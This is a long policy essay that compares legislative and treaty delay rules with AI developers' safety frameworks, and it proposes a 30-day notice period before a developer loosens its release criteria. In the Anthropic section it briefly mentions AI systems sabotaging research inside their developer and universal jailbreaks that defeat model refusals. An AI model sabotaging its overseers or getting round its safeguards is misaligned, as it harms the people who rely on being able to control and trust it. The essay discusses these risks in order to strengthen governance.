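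Governments have passed only seven Acts this way since 1911. Four came after the 1949 change, and the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* lists them as Acts on war crimes (1991), European elections (1999), sexual offences (2000) and hunting (2004). The Lords agreed to three other bills when they came back for a second session. The government had first removed ship repairers from one of these, a bill to nationalise aircraft and shipbuilding companies. The wait rarely changed the government's mind in these ten cases, but the count leaves out bills that ministers dropped instead of bringing back. For example, the Lords blocked two bills to restrict trial by jury, in 2000 and 2007, and the government never used the Parliament Act to revive them.

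The Lords defeated the government on 274 separate points in bills between 1999 and 2006, according to *A Stronger Second Chamber* (Russell, 2010). The government rejected the Lords' position outright in 42 percent of cases, made very minor concessions in 17 percent, and wholly or substantially accepted it in 40 percent. Ministers could have overturned any of these defeats with enough time and a loyal majority, but they often had neither, and on some issues their own backbenchers agreed with the Lords.

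The threat of delay also affects bills before they reach the Lords. After 1997, ministers had to write a plan for handling the Lords before they could introduce a bill, and colleagues might stop a bill that seemed unlikely to get through. The Hansard Society thinks nobody can accurately estimate how often the Lords gives way because it knows the Commons can override it.

Little of the House of Lords' record resembles cooling off. By Russell's figures, the Lords defeated the Labour government of 1974–9 about 75 times a year, but the Conservative governments of 1979–97 only 11 to 15 times a year. In 1975–6 the chamber had 292 active Conservative members and 149 Labour ones. Greater haste by Labour ministers presumably doesn't explain so large a gap, so the Lords seems to have used its power mainly against one party's programme.

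A recent bill failed because the Commons voted differently the second time. In June 2025 the Commons voted by 314 to 291 to legalise assisted dying for terminally ill adults in England and Wales, according to National Catholic Register's *UK Pro-Life Groups Hail ‘Great Victory’ as Assisted-Suicide Legislation Fails* (2026). The Lords "effectively talked it out", according to AP's *Bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales fails* (2026), and the bill died when the session ended in April 2026. The MP Lauren Edwards promised to reintroduce it, and the Institute for Government reported that supporters had suggested using the Parliament Act if the Lords blocked it again.

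On 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected the bill by 286 to 270, according to LifeNews' *British Parliament Defeats Bill to Legalize Assisted Suicide* (2026), an article by campaigners against the bill. Votes for the bill fell by 44 from 2025, and votes against it fell by five. There had been no general election in between, so many former supporters must have switched sides or not voted. The delay allowed the Commons to reverse itself, but that doesn't mean MPs had acted in a hot state in 2025. They had already debated the bill for months by then, and opponents had another fifteen months to persuade them.

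### Amendments that must survive an election

To amend the constitution, Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must pass the same text twice, with a general election in between. A simple majority is enough each time. The proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, so that voters have time to learn about it. A third of the members can also force an election-day referendum on the pending amendment.

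The actual wait depends on the electoral calendar. In spring 2022 the Riksdag first approved an amendment that allows limits on freedom of association for groups involved in terrorism. The election was in September, the second vote came in November, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2023. If the Riksdag had first voted just after an election, the wait could have lasted four years.

Sweden requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election between the votes. Unlike when a person sleeps on a decision, a newly elected parliament makes the second decision. This protects against a majority that has lost the voters' support, even if its members still feel just as strongly. The protection is weaker if the election is mainly about taxes or crime and few people base their vote on the amendment. Finland also requires an election between the votes, but the second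 vote needs a two-thirds majority.

Comparative studies of amendment rules can't show how much the delay itself matters. *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz, 1994) found that constitutions with harder procedures changed less often. *Does the constitutional amendment rule matter at all?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2015) found that a country's habit of amending predicted future amendments better than the formal difficulty did. Both studies used measures of difficulty that combine waits with supermajorities, referendums and other hurdles. Sweden, which requires a wait but only simple majorities, has amended its 1974 constitution many times, so such a rule clearly still allows frequent change.

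### Bills in print

California voters approved a much shorter legislative delay in 2016. Under Proposition 54, neither house may pass a bill until its final text has been in print and online for 72 hours. The measure was a response to "gut and amend", in which lawmakers replace the text of an old bill with something unrelated, often just before the session ends. An older rule makes new bills wait 30 days before a committee can act on them, and reusing an old bill avoids that wait.

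Party leaders have usually struck their deal before the 72 hours begin, so the wait mainly helps people who took no part in the negotiations. But any amendment restarts the 72 hours, so a member who finds a mistake on the last day of the session may have to choose between passing the bill with the mistake and losing it altogether.

Barack Obama set himself a similar delay. *Read the Bill Rule for Congress* quotes his campaign pledge to give the public five days to comment on any non-emergency bill before he signed it. He signed his first bill as president, on pay discrimination, two days after Congress passed it. He could ignore the delay because nobody else could enforce it.

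Advocates of delay rules often cite bad laws that legislators passed in a hurry. A standard British example is the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which the Commons passed in a day after a series of attacks. A study at a Scottish hospital found no fall in dog bites afterwards. Such examples are weak evidence for delay unless we also count hasty laws that worked and slower ones that failed. Legislators tend to hurry when a problem is urgent and poorly understood, and laws on such problems might turn out badly however long legislators took over them.

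Gratton, Guiso and colleagues (2021) found in *From Weber to Kafka* that Italy produced more poor-quality legislation after its politics became unstable in the early 1990s. They argue that politicians who expected short careers passed laws to look like reformers. This is some evidence that time pressure harms legislation, but a 72-hour wait would not make politicians expect longer careers. Good direct evidence on print rules is scarce. Researchers could produce it by counting how often a legislature has to correct its laws before and after adopting such a rule, and comparing this with legislatures that have none.

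### Waiting before a war

In 1913 and 1914, the American secretary of state William Jennings Bryan signed thirty treaties designed to let governments cool off before fighting. Each pair of countries agreed to send any dispute they couldn't settle through diplomacy to a five-member commission, which normally had a year to report. Neither country could go to war until the commission reported, but after that both were free to act as they liked.

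About twenty of the treaties came into force, but no government ever used one to prevent a war. Germany approved of the idea but didn't sign a treaty. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in 1915, Bryan wanted to offer Germany the same kind of inquiry. President Wilson preferred a sterner protest, and Bryan resigned. Only one commission ever decided a case, in 1992, when the United States and Chile used their 1914 treaty to settle compensation for a political murder in Washington in 1976.

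From 1920, the League of Nations required all its members to delay going to war. Under Article 12 of its Covenant, they had to submit any dispute likely to cause a rupture to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, then wait three months after the result before going to war. The Council had six months to report, so a country might have to wait nine months in all. Members were supposed to impose sanctions on any country that went to war sooner.

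The League's best result came in October 1925, after Greek troops invaded Bulgaria over a shooting on the border. The Council met within days and told both sides to withdraw. Greece complied and later paid compensation. A cooling-off rule makes sense for sudden quarrels like this one, but Greece was also a small country, and the great powers agreed on what it should do.

The League failed to stop governments with longer-term plans. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931 without declaring war. The League's investigators reported a year later, after Japan had set up a puppet state there. In December 1934, Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at Wal Wal, near the border of Italian Somaliland. Italy used the delay while the League examined the dispute to ship troops and supplies to East Africa, and in October 1935 it invaded Ethiopia. The Council declared that Italy had violated Article 12,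 but the sanctions that followed did not cover oil.

The United Nations Charter replaced the wait with a ban on the use of force, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. But Japan and Italy had already accepted a ban in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, whose signatories renounced war as an instrument of policy. Neither a delay nor a ban restrained a determined government when other powers were unwilling to stop it.

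### Waiting before a strike

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets the American president seek a delay when a strike or lockout would endanger national health or safety. The president first appoints a board to report on the dispute, then asks a federal court for an injunction that sends people back to work. If the parties haven't settled after 60 days, the board reports again. The government then has 15 days to hold a secret ballot of workers on the employer's last offer, and another 5 days to certify the result. The injunction ends after these 80 days, and the union may then strike.

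Presidents have used the procedure about three dozen times, mostly before 1980. Some disputes ended during the wait. In 1959 an injunction sent steelworkers back to work after a 116-day strike, and they settled in January 1960, before the injunction expired. In 2002 West Coast dockworkers and their employers agreed on a contract about six weeks into an injunction. In other disputes workers walked out soon after the injunction ended, as they did on the West Coast docks in 1948 and the East Coast docks in 1962.

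Ordinary workers nearly always rejected the employer's offer, so the ballot gave little evidence that they were calmer than their leaders. In 1948 the West Coast dockworkers boycotted the vote, and nobody cast a ballot. A dispute over pay has a continuing cause, so it is unlikely to fade in 80 days. Negotiators also tend to hold back concessions until a deadline, and an injunction sets a new one 80 days away. In the meantime an employer can build up stocks, and a union may miss the season when a strike would hurt most.

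We can't tell from this record how many settlements the wait produced. Some of the disputes that ended within 80 days would have ended anyway, and ordinary strikes are a poor comparison because presidents intervened in disputes that were unusually large and hard to settle.

### Who can declare an emergency

Some decisions are urgent, so most delay rules let someone shorten or skip the wait. Whether these exceptions become routine depends largely on who has to agree that there is an emergency.

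| Delay | Who can shorten it | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| New York: three days in print | The governor, by certifying facts that call for an immediate vote | None beyond the governor's |
| US House of Representatives: 72 hours in print | The House | Simple majority |
| California: 72 hours in print | The governor, to address a declared state of emergency, then the house that is voting | Two-thirds of that house's members |
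| Finland: an election before the second vote | Parliament | Five-sixths of votes cast |
| Sweden: nine months before the election | The Riksdag's constitutional committee | Five-sixths of the committee |
| Sweden: an election before the second vote | Nobody | No exception |

The governor's control over New York's exception is weak protection against haste, because the governor often wants the bill to pass. In 2005 the state's highest court decided that judges would not examine whether the governor's stated facts justified the hurry. Governor Andrew Cuomo used the power for same-sex marriage in 2011 and for a gun law in January 2013. There can be a good reason for haste even without a disaster. Three days' notice of the gun law, for example, might have set off a rush to buy the weapons it banned. *It Ain't Necessarily So* describes a similar power over spending. New York's legislature normally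 may not take up other appropriation bills until it has dealt with the governor's own, but the governor can lift this restriction by certifying that a bill is urgent, again without a supermajority.

The US House has a rule requiring 72 hours between the release of a bill's text and the vote, but any majority that can pass a bill can also waive the wait. The House sets the terms of debate for each major bill by majority vote, and those terms routinely waive objections under its other rules. On 21 December 2020, it passed a 5,593-page spending bill within hours of the text's release. The 72-hour rule therefore restrains the majority only when it fears looking hasty.

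California's rule is stricter. The legislature can waive it only by a two-thirds vote, and only for a bill that addresses a declared emergency. It did so in March 2020 to approve emergency money for the Covid-19 pandemic. One party has often held two-thirds of the seats as well as the governorship, so the vote requirement can be easy to meet. The emergency requirement probably limits waivers more, although the Covid-19 declaration lasted almost three years.

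Finland's five-sixths threshold forces a government to win over some of its opponents. In July 2024 parliament voted 167 to 31 to fast-track a temporary law that conflicted with the constitution by letting border guards turn away asylum seekers. The motion needed 165 votes, far more than the governing parties had. But a supermajority rule offers little protection when nearly all legislators share the same alarm. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, by margins that would have met Finland's threshold (357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate).

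An outsider can sometimes provide a better check. Under Taft-Hartley, the president has to persuade a judge that a strike endangers the country. In March 1978 a federal judge refused to extend an order against striking coal miners because the government hadn't shown an emergency. Judges don't have to face voters or negotiate the contract, though they can be too deferential or too slow.

Another safeguard is to let an urgent decision take effect at once but expire unless the legislature renews it. In 2009 the House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended that fast-tracked laws should normally include such a sunset clause. Like a confirmation rule, a sunset clause requires a second decision after a wait, but the first decision is in force during the wait. It therefore suits decisions whose effects can be undone. It would do little about the release of an AI model whose weights anyone can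 download, because the release can't be recalled. Legislators may also renew a law out of habit. Congress briefly extended sixteen Patriot Act surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006.

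## What AI developers' rules say about changing release criteria

An AI developer can loosen its release criteria and release a model under them the same day, whereas Sweden's parliament can't finish amending the constitution until after an election. The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contain no waiting period for such a change, and neither California's law on frameworks nor the European Union's code of practice clearly requires one. Most of these rules require a developer to disclose a change, and some also require reasons or a board's approval. But if the developer discloses the change on the day it takes effect, or a month later, outsiders have no time to object beforehand.

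### Anthropic's promise of notice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and has issued nine versions since September 2023. In the October 2024 version, it promised to update the public text before any change took effect, but set no minimum notice period. By February 2026 the promise was weaker. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires the company to share a new version "prior to or on its effective date", which allows a change to take effect the day it is published. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps that wording, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

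The stricter wording made little difference while it lasted. Anthropic keeps a dated list of changes on its website. For each of the six versions it issued between March 2025 and May 2026, the explanatory note has the same date as the change.

Changes to Anthropic's policy need several people's agreement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change. The board then approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. Board approval protects against one person's haste, but everyone involved may be under pressure from the same launch date. They need to agree only once, because Anthropic doesn't require them to confirm the decision later.

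| Version | Effective | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three; less specific safeguards; new internal reports | Mixed |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider covered by a security standard | Looser |
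| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause; new public risk reports and outside reviews | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the Trust over outside reviews | Stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
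| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see unredacted reports; redactions must be disclosed | Mixed |

The last column is a judgement that is sometimes hard to make. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help a capable team cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. It now covers damage comparable to that of Covid-19, which makes it stricter, but it also requires that the model be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which makes it looser. A one-way delay applies only to changes that loosen the rules, so someone would have to decide whether this change did.

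Some rules have been loosened after a developer failed to comply with them. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the deadline to six months, on the grounds that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be right, but a company that just found the deadline inconvenient would give the same reason, and an outsider would have trouble telling the difference.

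Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has published a roadmap of safety goals. It promises to "strive to avoid" making these goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The promise covers only the roadmap, and the company describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each powerful model and recommends safeguards. Under the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, leadership may approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't delay the decision by taking its time. Changes to the framework go through the same process. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 also commits the company to publishing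 material changes within 30 days of making them. The public could therefore learn of a looser rule four weeks after the company released a model under it.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework provides for a review at least once a year but sets no waiting period between a revision and its use. Meta's February 2025 framework and xAI's August 2025 framework don't set one either.

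The frameworks differ more in how visible a loosening would be. Some of xAI's criteria were numerical. To qualify for release, a model had to answer fewer than one in twenty requests for restricted information and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. The honesty threshold is very permissive, but anyone would notice if xAI raised it. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations ask a developer to make "a strong argument" that its models won't significantly increase the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A company can lower this kind of standard by accepting a weaker argument, and a delay that applied only to changes in the policy's text would not cover that.

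### When a rival releases a riskier model

Several frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most detailed clause. If another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, provided that it

- has rigorously confirmed what the other company did,
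- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- announces the adjustment publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

None of these conditions includes a wait. Confirming the facts would take some time, but OpenAI decides when it has confirmed them.

Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards help society only if every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others do. Meta's criteria can loosen without Meta deciding to change them. Its 2025 framework puts a model in the most dangerous category if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model may no longer qualify if a rival has already released one that enables the same attack.

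Anthropic has steadily widened the exception to its own rules. In its first policy, in 2023, it said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate. Under version 3.0, it may justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report.

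A rival's launch can be a sound reason to loosen a rule, since holding back a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available. But a company is most likely to exaggerate this reason when it is under pressure from a rival's launch.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

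This combination gives a developer a reason to amend its rules before it breaks them. A developer that releases a model in breach of its criteria risks a fine, but if it loosens the criteria first, it only has to publish an explanation afterwards, and the law sets no standard for that explanation. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, so an attentive reader might notice the change then.

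The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a wait. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. It must also give the Commission's AI Office access to the framework, and to any update, within five business days of confirming it.

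On the most natural reading of the chapter, the two-week deadline doesn't apply to updates, so a company that confirmed its framework last year can loosen it the day before a launch. The deadline is in Measure 1.1, which covers creating a framework. Measure 1.3 covers updates and requires a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but it doesn't repeat the deadline. Measure 1.4, which sets the five-business-day deadline, mentions the framework and its updates separately, so the drafters evidently knew how to include updates when they wanted to. The AI Office could argue that the framework a company relies on for a launch must itself be two weeks old, but the text offers little support for that.

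Suppose a developer decides on Monday 1 March 2027 to loosen a criterion and releases a model under the new criterion the next day. The table gives the date by which each rule would require the developer to tell someone.

| Rule | Who has to be told | Latest date | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | The public | 1 March | A record of the differences |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | 8 March | Yes |
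| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The public | 31 March | Not as part of the 30-day promise |
| California's SB 53 | The public | 31 March | Yes |

Only Anthropic's rule would provide any notice of the change before the model came out, and that notice would be one day. If the company made the change on 2 March instead, there would be no advance notice.

### Eight days in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time. Anthropic adopted the stricter protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established this.

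The change, which Anthropic described as "a minor revision" to a footnote, widened the group of insiders that the standard excluded. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new version excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" one. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as an employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights.

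Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog, which it still reprints. The standard addresses a weapons threat in which many people use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than from theft. It also thought that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The standard was also meant to guard against models that can automate research, and there the company expected the danger to come from sabotage by the AI itself inside the company.

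Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected publicly on 23 May, the day after the launch. He accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its own requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He also disputed that the change was minor. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get access to systems that process weights, and he guessed that it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't protect its weights from its own employees may not be able to protect them from outsiders either. A stolen model might spread widely or speed up the research of a less careful developer.

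Greenblatt's point about hackers seems the strongest, because Anthropic still meant the standard to stop organised criminals. Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers, who don't need to steal a model if they can trick the public one. The two sides also disagree about the number of employees with access, which Anthropic could have settled by publishing a figure.

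The changelog doesn't show whether Anthropic could have met the old standard by 22 May. If it couldn't have, the change was an override, because Anthropic loosened a criterion so that its model would pass. Otherwise, the change only corrected an overly broad rule, at an awkward time. The reasons Anthropic gave would have been just as good two months earlier, so the timing suggests that the approaching launch at least drew its attention to the footnote.

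The public in effect had eight days' notice between the revision and the launch. Greenblatt's criticism came on the ninth day, after the launch. As with the faulty Compound update, people who would object to a change may not notice it even though it is public. A mandatory two-week wait would have kept the old standard in force until 28 May, so Anthropic would have had to meet that standard, postpone the launch or start the change earlier.

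On 31 March Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It said that models don't develop dangerous capabilities in neat groups, so the promise would add "unnecessary complexity". Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 protections less than eight weeks later.

### The end of the commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies came close to hard self-binding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

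Version 3.0 ended this on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful one stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

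The company still promises to delay its models in two situations. Both involve what it calls "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
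| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their level of safety |

The most important case lies between these, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It also judges for itself whether it is ahead, and warns that it will often lack the information to know. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do with or without a policy.

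This change looks much less like a decision made in a hot state than the May 2025 change does. Anthropic was responding to competition, which would have been just as strong a month later, and its argument didn't depend on one launch. A waiting period probably wouldn't have changed the result, but it would have let employees, customers and critics respond while the old commitment still applied. They received the new policy on the day it took effect.

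Nine months later the company reached a threshold at which the difference matters. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), a newsletter article written with the help of a bot, quotes a 10 November amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company says it has met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing much of the research. Under version 3.4, reaching it leads to ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports, but the company doesn't have to stop anything while these are unfinished.

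Anthropic had also redefined this threshold several times. In July it specified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is much faster than it would be without AI. Zinner reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR later used the company's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect, though most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the wording to avoid the threshold, and it declared the threshold met in November anyway. But when a measurement is this close to a threshold, clarifying the definition can change the outcome, just as openly loosening it can.

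### Weakened commitments at other companies

Anthropic's changes are easy to criticise partly because it publishes a changelog and marked-up copies. In an assessment released in December 2025, the risk management group SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 35 percent. SaferAI also found that companies had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

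SaferAI graded what companies had written, not how safely they behave, and it had to judge whether each justification was clear. The finding also predates version 3.0, for which Anthropic gave its reasons at length. SB 53's requirement to justify changes took effect a month after the assessment came out, so later changes should be better explained. Some explanations are still very short. For its new weapons threshold in May 2026, Anthropic wrote only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

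### A wait before using new models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of delay. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company would wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the wait experimental. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better versions of themselves. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and he said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

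This wait restricts what Anthropic does with a model and doesn't apply to changes in the company's rules. The July text of the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention it, so Anthropic could shorten or abandon it without amending the policy. Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include speed limits of this kind, which would make them a legal requirement rather than the company's choice.

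Amodei also said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a delay to a release, but The Straits Times and Lotz report that pretraining was delayed. Separately, Anthropic had held back the general release of some new models because the classifiers it uses to detect misuse weren't good enough.

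During the postponement, the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This benefit came from having time to prepare and didn't depend on anyone calming down. We can't tell how many of the issues the same staff would have found without a delay. The episode does show that Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay that puts it at a disadvantage, even when no rule requires one. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, a judgment that Anthropic alone will make.

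## Whether a mandatory delay would suit AI developers better than a ban

Anthropic can end the delays it announced in November 2026 whenever it likes. A mandatory rule would bind a developer when it has most reason to hurry, with a finished model that fails one of the developer's own release criteria. The developer could override that criterion only if it gave at least 30 days' public written notice, with reasons, and its board then confirmed the decision.

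### How the rule would work

The 30 days begin when the developer publishes a complete notice, which sets the old wording beside the new and gives the reasons for the change. If the override is for a particular model, the notice also identifies the model and the test it failed. An incomplete notice would make the wait pointless, because in the experiments by Imas and colleagues an hour's delay changed decisions only when people already knew their options. If the developer rewrites its proposal midway, the 30 days begin again, as the 72 hours do for an amended bill in California.

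Thirty days is a plausible length, since Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving them, but no study shows that it is the right one. Eight days was evidently too short in May 2025, when Greenblatt criticized a changed footnote only after the launch.

The notice would go to the public, the staff and any regulator that supervises the framework. The developer would show details too dangerous to publish, such as a method for defeating a safeguard, to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer would tell the public whether the published reasons are a fair summary. Anthropic's policy already bars people with such an interest from reviewing its risk reports.

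Executives propose overriding a criterion, and the board confirms the override 30 to 60 days later, after answering the main objections in writing. If the board does nothing, the override lapses and the old criterion stays. Confirmation rules are risky for shoppers because they forget to confirm things they want, but a company with a product waiting will not forget. The 60-day deadline prevents executives from saving old approvals for later use.

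A change to a rule, test, definition or interpretation counts as loosening if it would let the developer release a model that would have failed before the change, or release one with weaker safeguards. If a revision is stricter in one respect and looser in another, like Anthropic's weapons threshold of May 2026, the developer can adopt the stricter part at once but has to wait to adopt the looser part. A model would have to meet the criteria as they stood 30 days before its release, plus any that the developer had tightened since, unless the board had confirmed an override.

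The emergency exception covers cases where releasing the model would prevent serious harm. Suppose hackers are exploiting a flaw in hospital software, and a new model can find a fix. The developer could immediately give the model to a small group of vetted defenders if someone outside the company agreed there was an emergency. The permission would expire after 30 days unless the board confirmed it in the usual way. A rival's launch would not qualify as an emergency. The exception would never allow a developer to publish the model's weights, because nobody can take them back when the permission expires.

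The table compares this rule with its two main alternatives, using a hypothetical developer that decides on 1 March 2027 to loosen a criterion its new model fails.

| Rule | When outsiders learn of the change | Earliest release | If critics find a mistake in the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure afterwards, as in California | By 31 March | 1 March | The developer can withdraw the model, if it hasn't published the weights |
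| 30-day delay | 1 March | 31 March | The board can drop or amend the change before release |
| Ban on overrides | No change takes place | When the model meets the old criterion | The question doesn't arise, but nobody can correct a bad criterion either |

A ban on overrides does not ban the model itself. The developer can still release it after improving it enough to pass.

### Why developers rewrite rigid promises

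According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which ended the company's commitment to pause. Karnofsky objects to "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to hear the Sirens safely. He argues that a company should bind itself only if it can foresee which action will be right, because a promise based on a wrong guess makes the right action harder to take.

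Karnofsky's main example is security. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection from state-backed hackers once its models reached the next levels of capability. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. He also doubted that a pause by one company would make the world safer while others continued.

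The promise also put staff under heavy pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed the next threshold, because Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down if they found that it had. Karnofsky doesn't think they reached unreasonable conclusions, but he felt the pressure himself.

Treating promises as unbreakable can also lead companies to promise less. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would see later changes as dishonourable. The British gambling regulator similarly worried that long waits might put customers off setting limits at all.

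A 30-day delay reduces all of these problems. A misguided criterion would last only about another month, and a developer that admitted its model had crossed a line would face a short wait instead of an indefinite pause. Developers would still be somewhat tempted to declare their models safe, because doing so avoids even the short wait. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to make a case identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic dropped that requirement in Version 3.0 two weeks later.

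Karnofsky wants some friction in changing the policy, though less than this rewrite involved. He also opposed leaving the change until the last moment, because other developers might conclude they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. A notice rule would push companies toward the early, reasoned revisions he prefers.

Some critics of version 3.0 reply that Anthropic employees had described the old policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. According to GovAI, an escape clause in a footnote had always made the commitments conditional in principle, but Anthropic failed to correct the impression that they were firm. A developer with a delay rule would state from the start how its promises can change, so fewer people would mistake them for permanent.

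### What notice lets outsiders do

Four days after the launch of Claude Opus 4, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a public comment period in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a discussion thread that Greenblatt began in 2024. Cotton-Barratt had first defended late changes to standards. He argued that if a developer understands a risk poorly in advance, it may learn more as a launch approaches and then reasonably decide that a lower standard is enough.

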